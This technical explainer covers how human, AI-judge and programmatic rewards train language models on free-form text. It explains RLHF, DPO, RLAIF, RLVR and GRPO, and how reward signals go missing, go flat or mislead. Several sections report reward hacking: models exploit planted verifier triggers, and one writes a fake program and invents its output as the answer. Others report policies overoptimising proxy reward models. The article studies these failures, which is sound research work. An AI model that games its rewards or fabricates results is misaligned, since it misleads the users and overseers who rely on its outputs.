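# Where human, AI-judged and verifiable rewards fail for free-form text

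## Three sources of feedback for training a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first fit it to an enormous body of existing writing, a stage called pretraining. The model can then continue almost any passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation may not be what the user asked for. Given a question, for example, the model may add ten more questions instead of answering, because web pages often list questions together. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, in which they adjust the model's behaviour using examples and feedback on its own outputs. The feedback comes from people, other language models, or programs that check answers. Each source works only where it can tell better outputs from worse ones, which is hard for all three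 when the output is free-form text such as a translation or a story.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Imitation achieves a lot, but, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, it optimises the match with the examples token by token, which is only an indirect proxy for the quality of a whole response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a practical reason to go beyond imitation, which is that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one.

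In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy is a rule for choosing actions. When RL is used to train a language model, the model is the policy and its action is a response $y$, which it produces with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ given a prompt $x$. Training repeats three steps. The policy samples one or more outputs, called rollouts, for a prompt. Each rollout then receives a numerical score, called the reward. Finally, an update changes the model's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The update only shifts probability among texts the policy already writes occasionally and never supplies a better one, so the result depends heavily on whether the rewards rank those texts correctly.

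Ranking responses is harder for some prompts than for others. A request for the product 17 × 24 has one correct answer, 408. A request to translate the German idiom "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof" into English has several. The idiom literally means "I only understand train station", and Germans say it when they don't understand something at all. "It's all Greek to me" and "I haven't a clue what you're on about" are both good translations, and the choice between them depends on who is talking to whom. For a 300-word story about a lighthouse keeper, the number of acceptable answers is practically unlimited, and they range from dull to memorable.

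The idiom and the story are examples of free-form generation, which covers writing tasks that have no single correct output and that many different texts fulfil to different degrees. An answer that can be written as "408" or "four hundred and eight" doesn't qualify, because the two texts are equally correct.

Tasks of this kind are a large part of what people want from language models. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), contractors sorted prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. About 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% were classification or question answering. These figures come from one company's customers before ChatGPT, and today's mix surely differs.

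### Human comparisons: RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) started with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks whose reward nobody knows how to write down, such as scrambling an egg, so they learned the reward from people. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People labelled less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

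Other researchers later applied the method to text, with summarization among the first uses. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow a wide range of instructions, and their three steps became the standard pipeline.

The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 on demonstrations that about 40 contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs per prompt for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. This was a language model whose last layer they had replaced so that it returns a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. In the last step, which involved no people, the policy wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model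 scored them.

What turns comparisons into numbers is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

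Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, as Christiano and colleagues point out. Suppose the reward model scores "It's all Greek to me" one point above the word-for-word version. The formula then predicts that a labeller will choose the idiomatic version 73% of the time. A gap of three points means 95%, and a gap of zero means a coin toss. To fit the model, the researchers minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

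averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the output the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected. The loss is small when the model already scores the winner well above the loser, and large when it has them confidently the wrong way round.

Because the formula uses only the gaps between scores, the comparisons don't determine the scores' absolute level. Liu and colleagues note that adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. People's choices also don't fit the formula perfectly. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or incomparable, which removed the pair from the data. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person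 answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the better clip is.

One might now simply train the policy to earn as much reward as possible. In practice developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

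Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' probability distributions over responses differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates how good a response is. It was trained on comparisons between outputs of models close to the starting point, so a policy far from that point may produce texts that score high without being good.

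Ouyang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also limits the size of each update. PPO needs another network, a value model, to estimate the expected reward, so that the update can depend on whether a rollout did better or worse than expected. With the policy, the reference policy and the reward model, this makes four models in memory at once, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists among the method's main drawbacks.

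Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT in 85 ± 3% of cases. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of the 40 people who trained it.

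A year later *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The penalised objective above has an exact solution: the best policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solve this for the reward and you get $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both outputs in a pair and the Bradley–Terry formula only looks at the difference, so it drops out. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

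$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred text more than that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. It keeps two models in memory instead of four. In its standard form, it samples no new text during training, so the policy learns from a fixed set of texts, and Xiao and colleagues report that it performs worse than RLHF on prompts unlike those in the data. DPO changes how training uses the comparisons but doesn't determine their source, which need not be people.

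### A model as the labeller: RLAIF

Human comparisons are expensive, and in December 2022 Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of them in *Constitutional AI*. They aimed to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, using no human labels for harm. The only human guidance on harm was a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples.

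Their procedure had a supervised part and a reinforcement learning part. In the supervised part, a model answered prompts that people or models had designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answer in light of a principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning part, this fine-tuned model produced two responses to a prompt, labelled (A) and (B), and another model was asked which better fit a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers used the probabilities this model gave to "A" and "B" as the label. Such a label can be soft, say 0.7 against 0.3, whereas a single human choice is all or nothing. The researchers then trained a reward model on the labels and ran RL against it, as in RLHF. Bai and colleagues named the method RL from AI feedback (RLAIF).

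AI feedback was at first combined with human feedback. The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by the model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. Crowdworkers then judged the resulting assistant clearly more harmless than assistants trained on human labels for both. The comparison slightly favors the new method because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an engaged answer over an equally harmless but evasive one, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

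In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google ran a cleaner test, training the same small policy on the same tasks with either human labels (RLHF) or labels from a larger model of the same family, PaLM 2 (RLAIF). The labelling model read a text and two candidate responses, and the researchers took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as its preference. They repeated this with the candidates in reverse order and averaged the results, because the order alone can affect the model's preference. Human evaluators then compared the trained policies with a baseline that had only had supervised fine-tuning. For summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the RLAIF policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the RLHF policy 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two policies did about equally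 well when compared directly. RLAIF did better on harmless dialogue, with 88% harmless responses against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

Since people did the final judging, these results are good evidence that a model can stand in for human labellers on tasks of this kind. It is less clear how far the finding extends, because a judge can check a summary against its source, while some other free-form text, such as the lighthouse story, has no source.

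Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. In this variant, direct RLAIF, a language model rates each rollout from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. Instead of taking the single likeliest rating, the researchers weight every rating by its probability:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

A language model that scores or compares outputs is called an AI judge. Its score for an output can be the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model puts a probability of 0.5 on a 7 for a story about a lighthouse, 0.3 on an 8 and 0.2 on a 6, the story scores 7.1. The researchers then rescale the score to between −1 and 1. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained with this judge to the baseline's 74% of the time.

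### A program as the checker: RLVR

A few lines of code are enough to grade a response to 17 × 24. They extract the final answer, compare it with 408 and return a reward of 1 or 0.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this idea reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. They built Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models, at the Allen Institute for AI, using RLVR as the last training stage after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A verifier replaces the reward model, and the policy earns a reward only if the verifier confirms that its output is correct. They applied RLVR to mathematics and to instructions precise enough for a program to check. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest model (405 billion parameters) scored 63.4 after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR, so part of the gain from RLVR was recovery of what DPO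 had lost. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat in which a language model picks the better response, the score rose only from 49.8 to 51.4 in the RLVR stage.

The method became famous two months later, in January 2025, with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) credits it with popularising RLVR and says that RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models. DeepSeek first trained a variant, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the prescribed tags. DeepSeek checked program code by running it against test cases. During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

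The update rule came from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and goes by the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It does away with PPO's value model. To find out whether a rollout did better than expected, GRPO compares it with other rollouts for the same prompt. The policy samples a group of $G$ outputs, the verifier gives them the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each output receives an advantage:

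$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

The advantage is the output's reward minus the group's average $\bar{r}$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$, which measures how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. R1-Zero's training used groups of 16. If 4 of 16 attempts at 17 × 24 end in 408, the average reward for correctness is 0.25, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is nearly 4, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. The rewards don't have to be 0 or 1 or come from a program, so a reward model's scores work too.

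DeepSeek's R1-Zero reasoned well but was of limited use for writing and open-ended questions, which DeepSeek attributed to the narrow focus of its rule-based training. DeepSeek therefore gave the full R1 further supervised training on data that included writing, and used a reward model for general prompts. The paper presents this reward model as a way to capture human preferences, but the helpfulness labels came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which makes this RLAIF in the terms used above. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, with the order assigned at random, and DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear gap in average score. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which the reward rises while real quality stays the same or falls. Under this scheme,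 an answer to 17 × 24 would be scored by rules and a lighthouse story by the reward model.

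## What a feedback signal is and how it can be lost

Training uses a reward only to decide which of the policy's outputs to make more likely. The feedback signal is the part of the reward that helps with this by separating the policy's better outputs from its worse ones. The signal is missing if nothing can score the outputs, flat if all outputs for the same prompt get the same score, and misleading if the score rises with something other than quality.

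The feedback signal for translations of "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof" can be missing, flat or misleading. A program that extracts a number and compares it with an answer key finds no number in a translation, so the signal is missing. An AI judge that rates every translation 7 out of 10 gives a flat signal. A judge that rates longer translations higher gives a misleading signal, because the policy can raise its score by padding.

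The remedy for a missing signal is another kind of scorer, and for a flat one it is either a scorer that detects finer differences or rollouts that differ more. A misleading signal is the hardest to notice because the reward rises as it would in a successful run, and longer training can make the damage worse.

### No score at all

Missing signals occur even in mathematics. Many problems require a proof, and proofs are hard to verify accurately, as Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. Developers can leave such prompts out of training or score them another way, as DeepSeek did when it used a reward model for general prompts. They can't leave the score blank, because the update requires a number. If the checker returns 0 whenever it finds nothing to compare, every rollout for that prompt gets 0, and the policy receives a flat signal instead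 of a missing one. The prompt then looks extremely difficult in the training log, even though its answers were never checked.

### The same score for every rollout

Suppose the policy writes eight translations of the idiom and the judge gives each of them a 7. GRPO subtracts the group's average, also 7, from each score, so every translation has an advantage of zero. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is zero here, so implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor.) The update changes nothing, and the same would be true if all eight scores were 2 or all eight were 10.

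Even a perfect verifier can produce flat groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight independent attempts form a flat group is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is below 1% when the policy succeeds half the time, but 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty, nearly always because all eight attempts fail. Gupta and Joshi note that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out flat groups. This avoids wasted updates, but the policy still learns nothing from those prompts.

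Nearly flat scores are more awkward because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the gap between scores. If seven translations get a 7 and one gets an 8, the best one has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If the best one gets only 7.01, the advantages are practically the same. This is fine if the hundredth of a point reflects quality, but if it is noise in the judge's scoring, the policy gets an equally large update in an arbitrary direction.

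Without that division, small gaps produce small updates. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out what this means for reward models. Their central quantity is the reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

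Reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two outputs drawn independently from the policy. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy instead, which is the share of pairs it puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. If three lighthouse stories deserve a 2, a 5 and a 9, a reward model that scores them 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03 is perfectly accurate, but its scores have almost no variance.

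Razin and colleagues proved that training with such a reward model is slow. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training. It arises because low variance makes the objective nearly flat and keeps its higher derivatives small, so the slope can't steepen quickly during training.

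They also proved that a very inaccurate reward model can do better than a perfect one. For example, a reward model might score one excellent story far above the others and rank the others in the wrong order. Nearly all its comparisons are wrong, yet a policy trained on it quickly learns to write the excellent story. The proof covers a simplified policy in which each possible output has its own adjustable number, so the researchers tested the idea on real language models.

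In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold judge, which means its scores stood in for true quality in the experiment but shouldn't be taken as the truth. Five ordinary reward models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, with reward variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers also compressed ArmoRM's own scores without changing their order, which gave 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11.

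As measured by the gold judge, the policy trained on the squeezed scores improved significantly more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one ordinary reward model even worked better than ArmoRM's unsqueezed scores, whose variance was 0.26. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but to produce slow improvement. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

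Reward variance also depends on the policy. A judge that easily tells a beginner's stories from a professional's may give all of the professional's stories the same score. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several starting policies, the best reward model changed from policy to policy. High variance helps only when the scores rank outputs correctly. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but this didn't translate into a higher true reward because the model was inaccurate.

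### A score that follows something else

To measure how far a score points the right way, start with the simplest case, a verifier that accepts or rejects. Let $z$ be 1 if an output is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $r$ be the reward, also 1 or 0. The false-positive rate FP is the probability that an incorrect output earns the reward, and the false-negative rate FN is the probability that a correct one doesn't. An incorrect output therefore earns FP on average and a correct one earns 1 − FN. One formula covers both cases:

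$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid z] = \mathrm{FP} + (1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN})\, z$$

The first term is the same for every output, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. This leaves the true difference multiplied by $J = 1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN}$, known as Youden's J and proposed in 1950. With an FP of 0.10 and an FN of 0.30, an incorrect output gets an average reward of 0.10 and a correct one gets 0.70. The gap is 0.60, which is 60% of the true difference of 1.

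Training can still improve a policy when most of the outputs the verifier rewards are wrong. Suppose the verifier rewards 70% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones, and only 5% of the policy's outputs are correct. Of every 1,000 outputs, it rewards about 35 correct ones and 95 incorrect ones, so 73% of the rewards are mistakes. Training still favours correct outputs on average because each one is more likely to be rewarded than an incorrect one.

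Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a prediction about the whole course of training. They treat the policy as choosing between good and bad ways of answering a prompt and follow $p$, the total probability of the bad ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so the average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by $J/\sigma$. In the simplest version of their model, with one good and one bad way of answering, $p$ changes at the rate

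$$\dot{p} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. Above zero, bad answers die out. At zero, nothing changes except by chance, and below zero the bad answers take over. As long as $J$ is positive its size affects only the speed, and the researchers estimate that training at $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. They call this "rate, not fate".

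The researchers tested the prediction by training the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Unit tests supplied the correct verdicts, and the researchers flipped some at random to produce the error rates they wanted. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were as follows.

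| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The turning point matches the theory's prediction. The collapse at −0.1 may look steeper than noise alone would make it, because a deteriorating model can write answers so long that the software cuts them off and scores them 0, which adds false negatives. The claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged is less well supported, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the curves would have ended.

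False positives do more harm than false negatives in the two runs at $J = 0.3$, and $\sigma$ may explain why. At the start, roughly 13% of answers are correct. A verifier that rejects 70% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones gives few rewards, so $\sigma$ is about 0.19. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones gives rewards often, and $\sigma$ is about 0.44. Dividing 0.3 by $\sigma$ gives an average advantage gap of 1.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

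The standard RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens the prediction further. Rad and colleagues switched this penalty off in their experiments. In their theory, a policy trained with the penalty settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller $J$ weakens the reward's effect, so the policy settles closer to the starting model, and longer training doesn't move it further away.

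### Errors the policy can learn to produce

The mathematics of $J$ assumes that errors are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. The policy can't learn to cause such errors because no other feature of its text makes them more likely.

Language models can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random 40% of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems was rewarded and no right answer was. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Training failed only at a flip rate of 50%, where the rewards carry no information. These results fit the theory, since a 40% flip rate means $J = 0.2$ and a 50% rate means $J = 0$.

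Llama-3.1-8B, however, tolerated the noise poorly. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at 30% flips, even though $J$ is still 0.4 there and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability. They think a solution with a wrong final answer often contains useful reasoning, so rewarding it does little harm to a model that already reasons well.

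In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was rewarded for using phrases such as "First I need to", regardless of its answers. Each phrase earned 0.025, up to a total of 1. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then declined because it kept revisiting finished solutions until it ran out of room to state the answer.

This suggests that much of the gain came from habits the model had acquired in pretraining, so the 72.02% is weaker evidence that noisy rewards can teach something new. The benchmark may also explain part of the gain. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which purely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, that model could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them, so it had probably seen many of them before. Researchers still disagree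 about how much this exposure explains, but we shouldn't expect a model learning an unfamiliar task to tolerate noisy rewards as well.

Many real errors are systematic, meaning that they depend on some property of the text. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. They planted one error at a time in the verifier and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. With a correct verifier, both models went from getting about 20% of sums right to about 90%.

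Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned arithmetic. OLMo learned to repeat certain English words, which kept the language detector from recognizing its answers as English. Both models still improved at arithmetic because only correct sums earned the reward.

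False positives did more harm. In one condition, any answer containing a chosen word earned the reward, whether or not the answer was correct. Training stalled when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed when it was "python". Gupta and Joshi report that the trained model got 64.3% of sums right with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

A model can open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly. But the model that learned to write "python" wrote a short program along with the word, made up the program's output and gave that number as its answer. Rewarding the word therefore also rewarded the habit of making up results.

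Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage each output would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Frequent phrases with a negative value led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear before they could do damage. Phrases with a positive value, even rare ones, usually led to a plateau because they spread together with correct answers.

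The policy can exploit an error of this kind by learning to produce the feature that triggers it. The false-positive rate rises as it does so, which makes $J$ measured before training a poor guide. Collapse occurred even when the rate was very low at the start. Once every rollout contains the trigger, every rollout earns the reward. $J$ is then zero and the signal is flat, so it does not push the policy back.

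A verifier with a lower error rate can still lead to a worse training outcome. In another condition, the verifier accepted any answer within a fixed distance of the correct one, and training plateaued. When Egashira and colleagues kept only the half of this range above the correct answer, or only the half below, the verifier made fewer mistakes, but the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range pushed the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

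Using a correct verifier at one step in ten was enough to make the plateaus temporary, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the trigger usually stayed, and the model learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Sums are easy to check this often, but stories would require repeated judgments from a reliable reader during training, if one exists.

These experiments used short sums and planted errors, so they don't show how often a real verifier has an exploitable flaw. They do show that a scorer's error rate is not enough to predict its effect on training. A judge that occasionally gives a story an extra point at random may only slow training down, but if it gives the point whenever the lighthouse keeper is a widower, the policy can learn to write about widowers.

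### Quality under growing pressure

Reward models return graded scores, so they have no false positives in the strict sense, but a policy can exploit them in the same way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the gold judge, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For RL, they fitted the gold score with the curve

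$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. A larger $\beta$ relative to $\alpha$ brings the peak closer to the starting model, and optimisation past the peak makes the policy worse.

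This decline is called overoptimisation. Early in training, the policy can raise its score by writing better texts of the kind the proxy was trained on. As those gains run out, more of the remaining high-scoring texts are unfamiliar ones that the proxy overrates. Razin and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their less accurate reward models. These gave a fast start, but in longer training the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A reward model with high variance and modest accuracy can therefore be better for a short run but worse for a long one.

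To find where quality peaks, developers need a measure of quality that the policy isn't training on. They can't locate the peak from the penalty for drifting from the starting model or from a limit on the number of steps.

### Where nobody can say what is right

Computing Youden's $J$ requires each output to be objectively right or wrong. An answer to 17 × 24 is. A translation is only partly so, because "I only eat at train stations" is wrong for any speaker of German, but the choice between "It's all Greek to me" and "I haven't a clue" depends on the speaker and the situation. The lighthouse story may be neither right nor wrong. If one careful reader finds it moving and another finds it sentimental, nobody can say whether a high score is a false positive, so we can't count the false positives and false negatives needed to compute $J$.

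The experiments above avoid the difficulty because each started with a standard of truth. Rad and colleagues had unit tests, Egashira and colleagues had arithmetic, and Razin and colleagues chose a gold judge. Developers working on stories can also choose a standard, such as the preferences of a particular group of readers. A figure like $J$ then measures agreement with those readers.

For comparisons, the nearest equivalent is $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of pairs on which the scorer agrees with the standard. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random guessing. Lv and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on open-ended requests for help, with human ratings of helpfulness as the standard. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, which makes $2a - 1$ equal to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies on 200 requests. The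 policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net margin of only 4%, but the policy trained with the 65% model was clearly worse. Human evaluators broadly agreed with GPT-4o. So moderate inaccuracy seems tolerable for this kind of text too, at least over 200 training steps.

Suppose readers split 60 to 40 over which of two stories is better. A scorer that always sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen reader only 60% of the time, which gives 0.2. A scorer that makes random mistakes on 40% of pairs where everyone agrees also gets 0.2, but when readers are split, neither the majority-siding scorer nor any of the readers has made a mistake.

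Accepting or rejecting texts has another drawback when many different texts are good. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that, even with a perfect verifier, GRPO gradually concentrates the policy on whichever kind of good answer it favoured at the start. This does no harm when every good answer is the same number, such as 408, but a policy trained this way on lighthouse stories would drift towards writing one acceptable story over and over.

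## Human preferences and their cost, noise and blind spots

When a text has no correct answer, the natural standard is what readers prefer, and RLHF gets this from human raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the method assumes that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the truth. They treat these assumptions as matters of degree, which hold better when one output is obviously worse than when the choice depends on values or taste. Raters also have to be paid, which limits how much of the training they see.

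### What a comparison costs

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a human comparison of two summaries cost $0.67, based on about 304 words of reading and Google Cloud's price of $0.11 per 50 words for human classification. A label from a language model cost $0.06. The estimate leaves out rater training, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the model.

The price gap between human and AI labels is much wider in later figures. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated since) puts the 2026 price of a human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and a model's at less than a cent. Using a model also saves money because it can rank many outputs at once. In *HRLAIF* (2024), having three people label a single pair cost ¥6.3, while having GPT-3.5 label all nine responses to a prompt cost ¥0.32.

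The price of a human judgment depends on how much care the task demands. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained annotators spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. There were fewer than 20 of them, and they produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for a three-minute judgment of an answer and up to $9 for a ten-minute judgment of a program.

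In a training run with 10,000 prompts and 16 rollouts each, one human judgment per rollout, at $1, would cost $160,000. A team working at the Skywork pace would need more than a year, and training would have to wait for its judgments at every step. People therefore judge almost none of the rollouts. A reward model scores the rest, using comparisons that people made earlier, mostly of texts from other policies.

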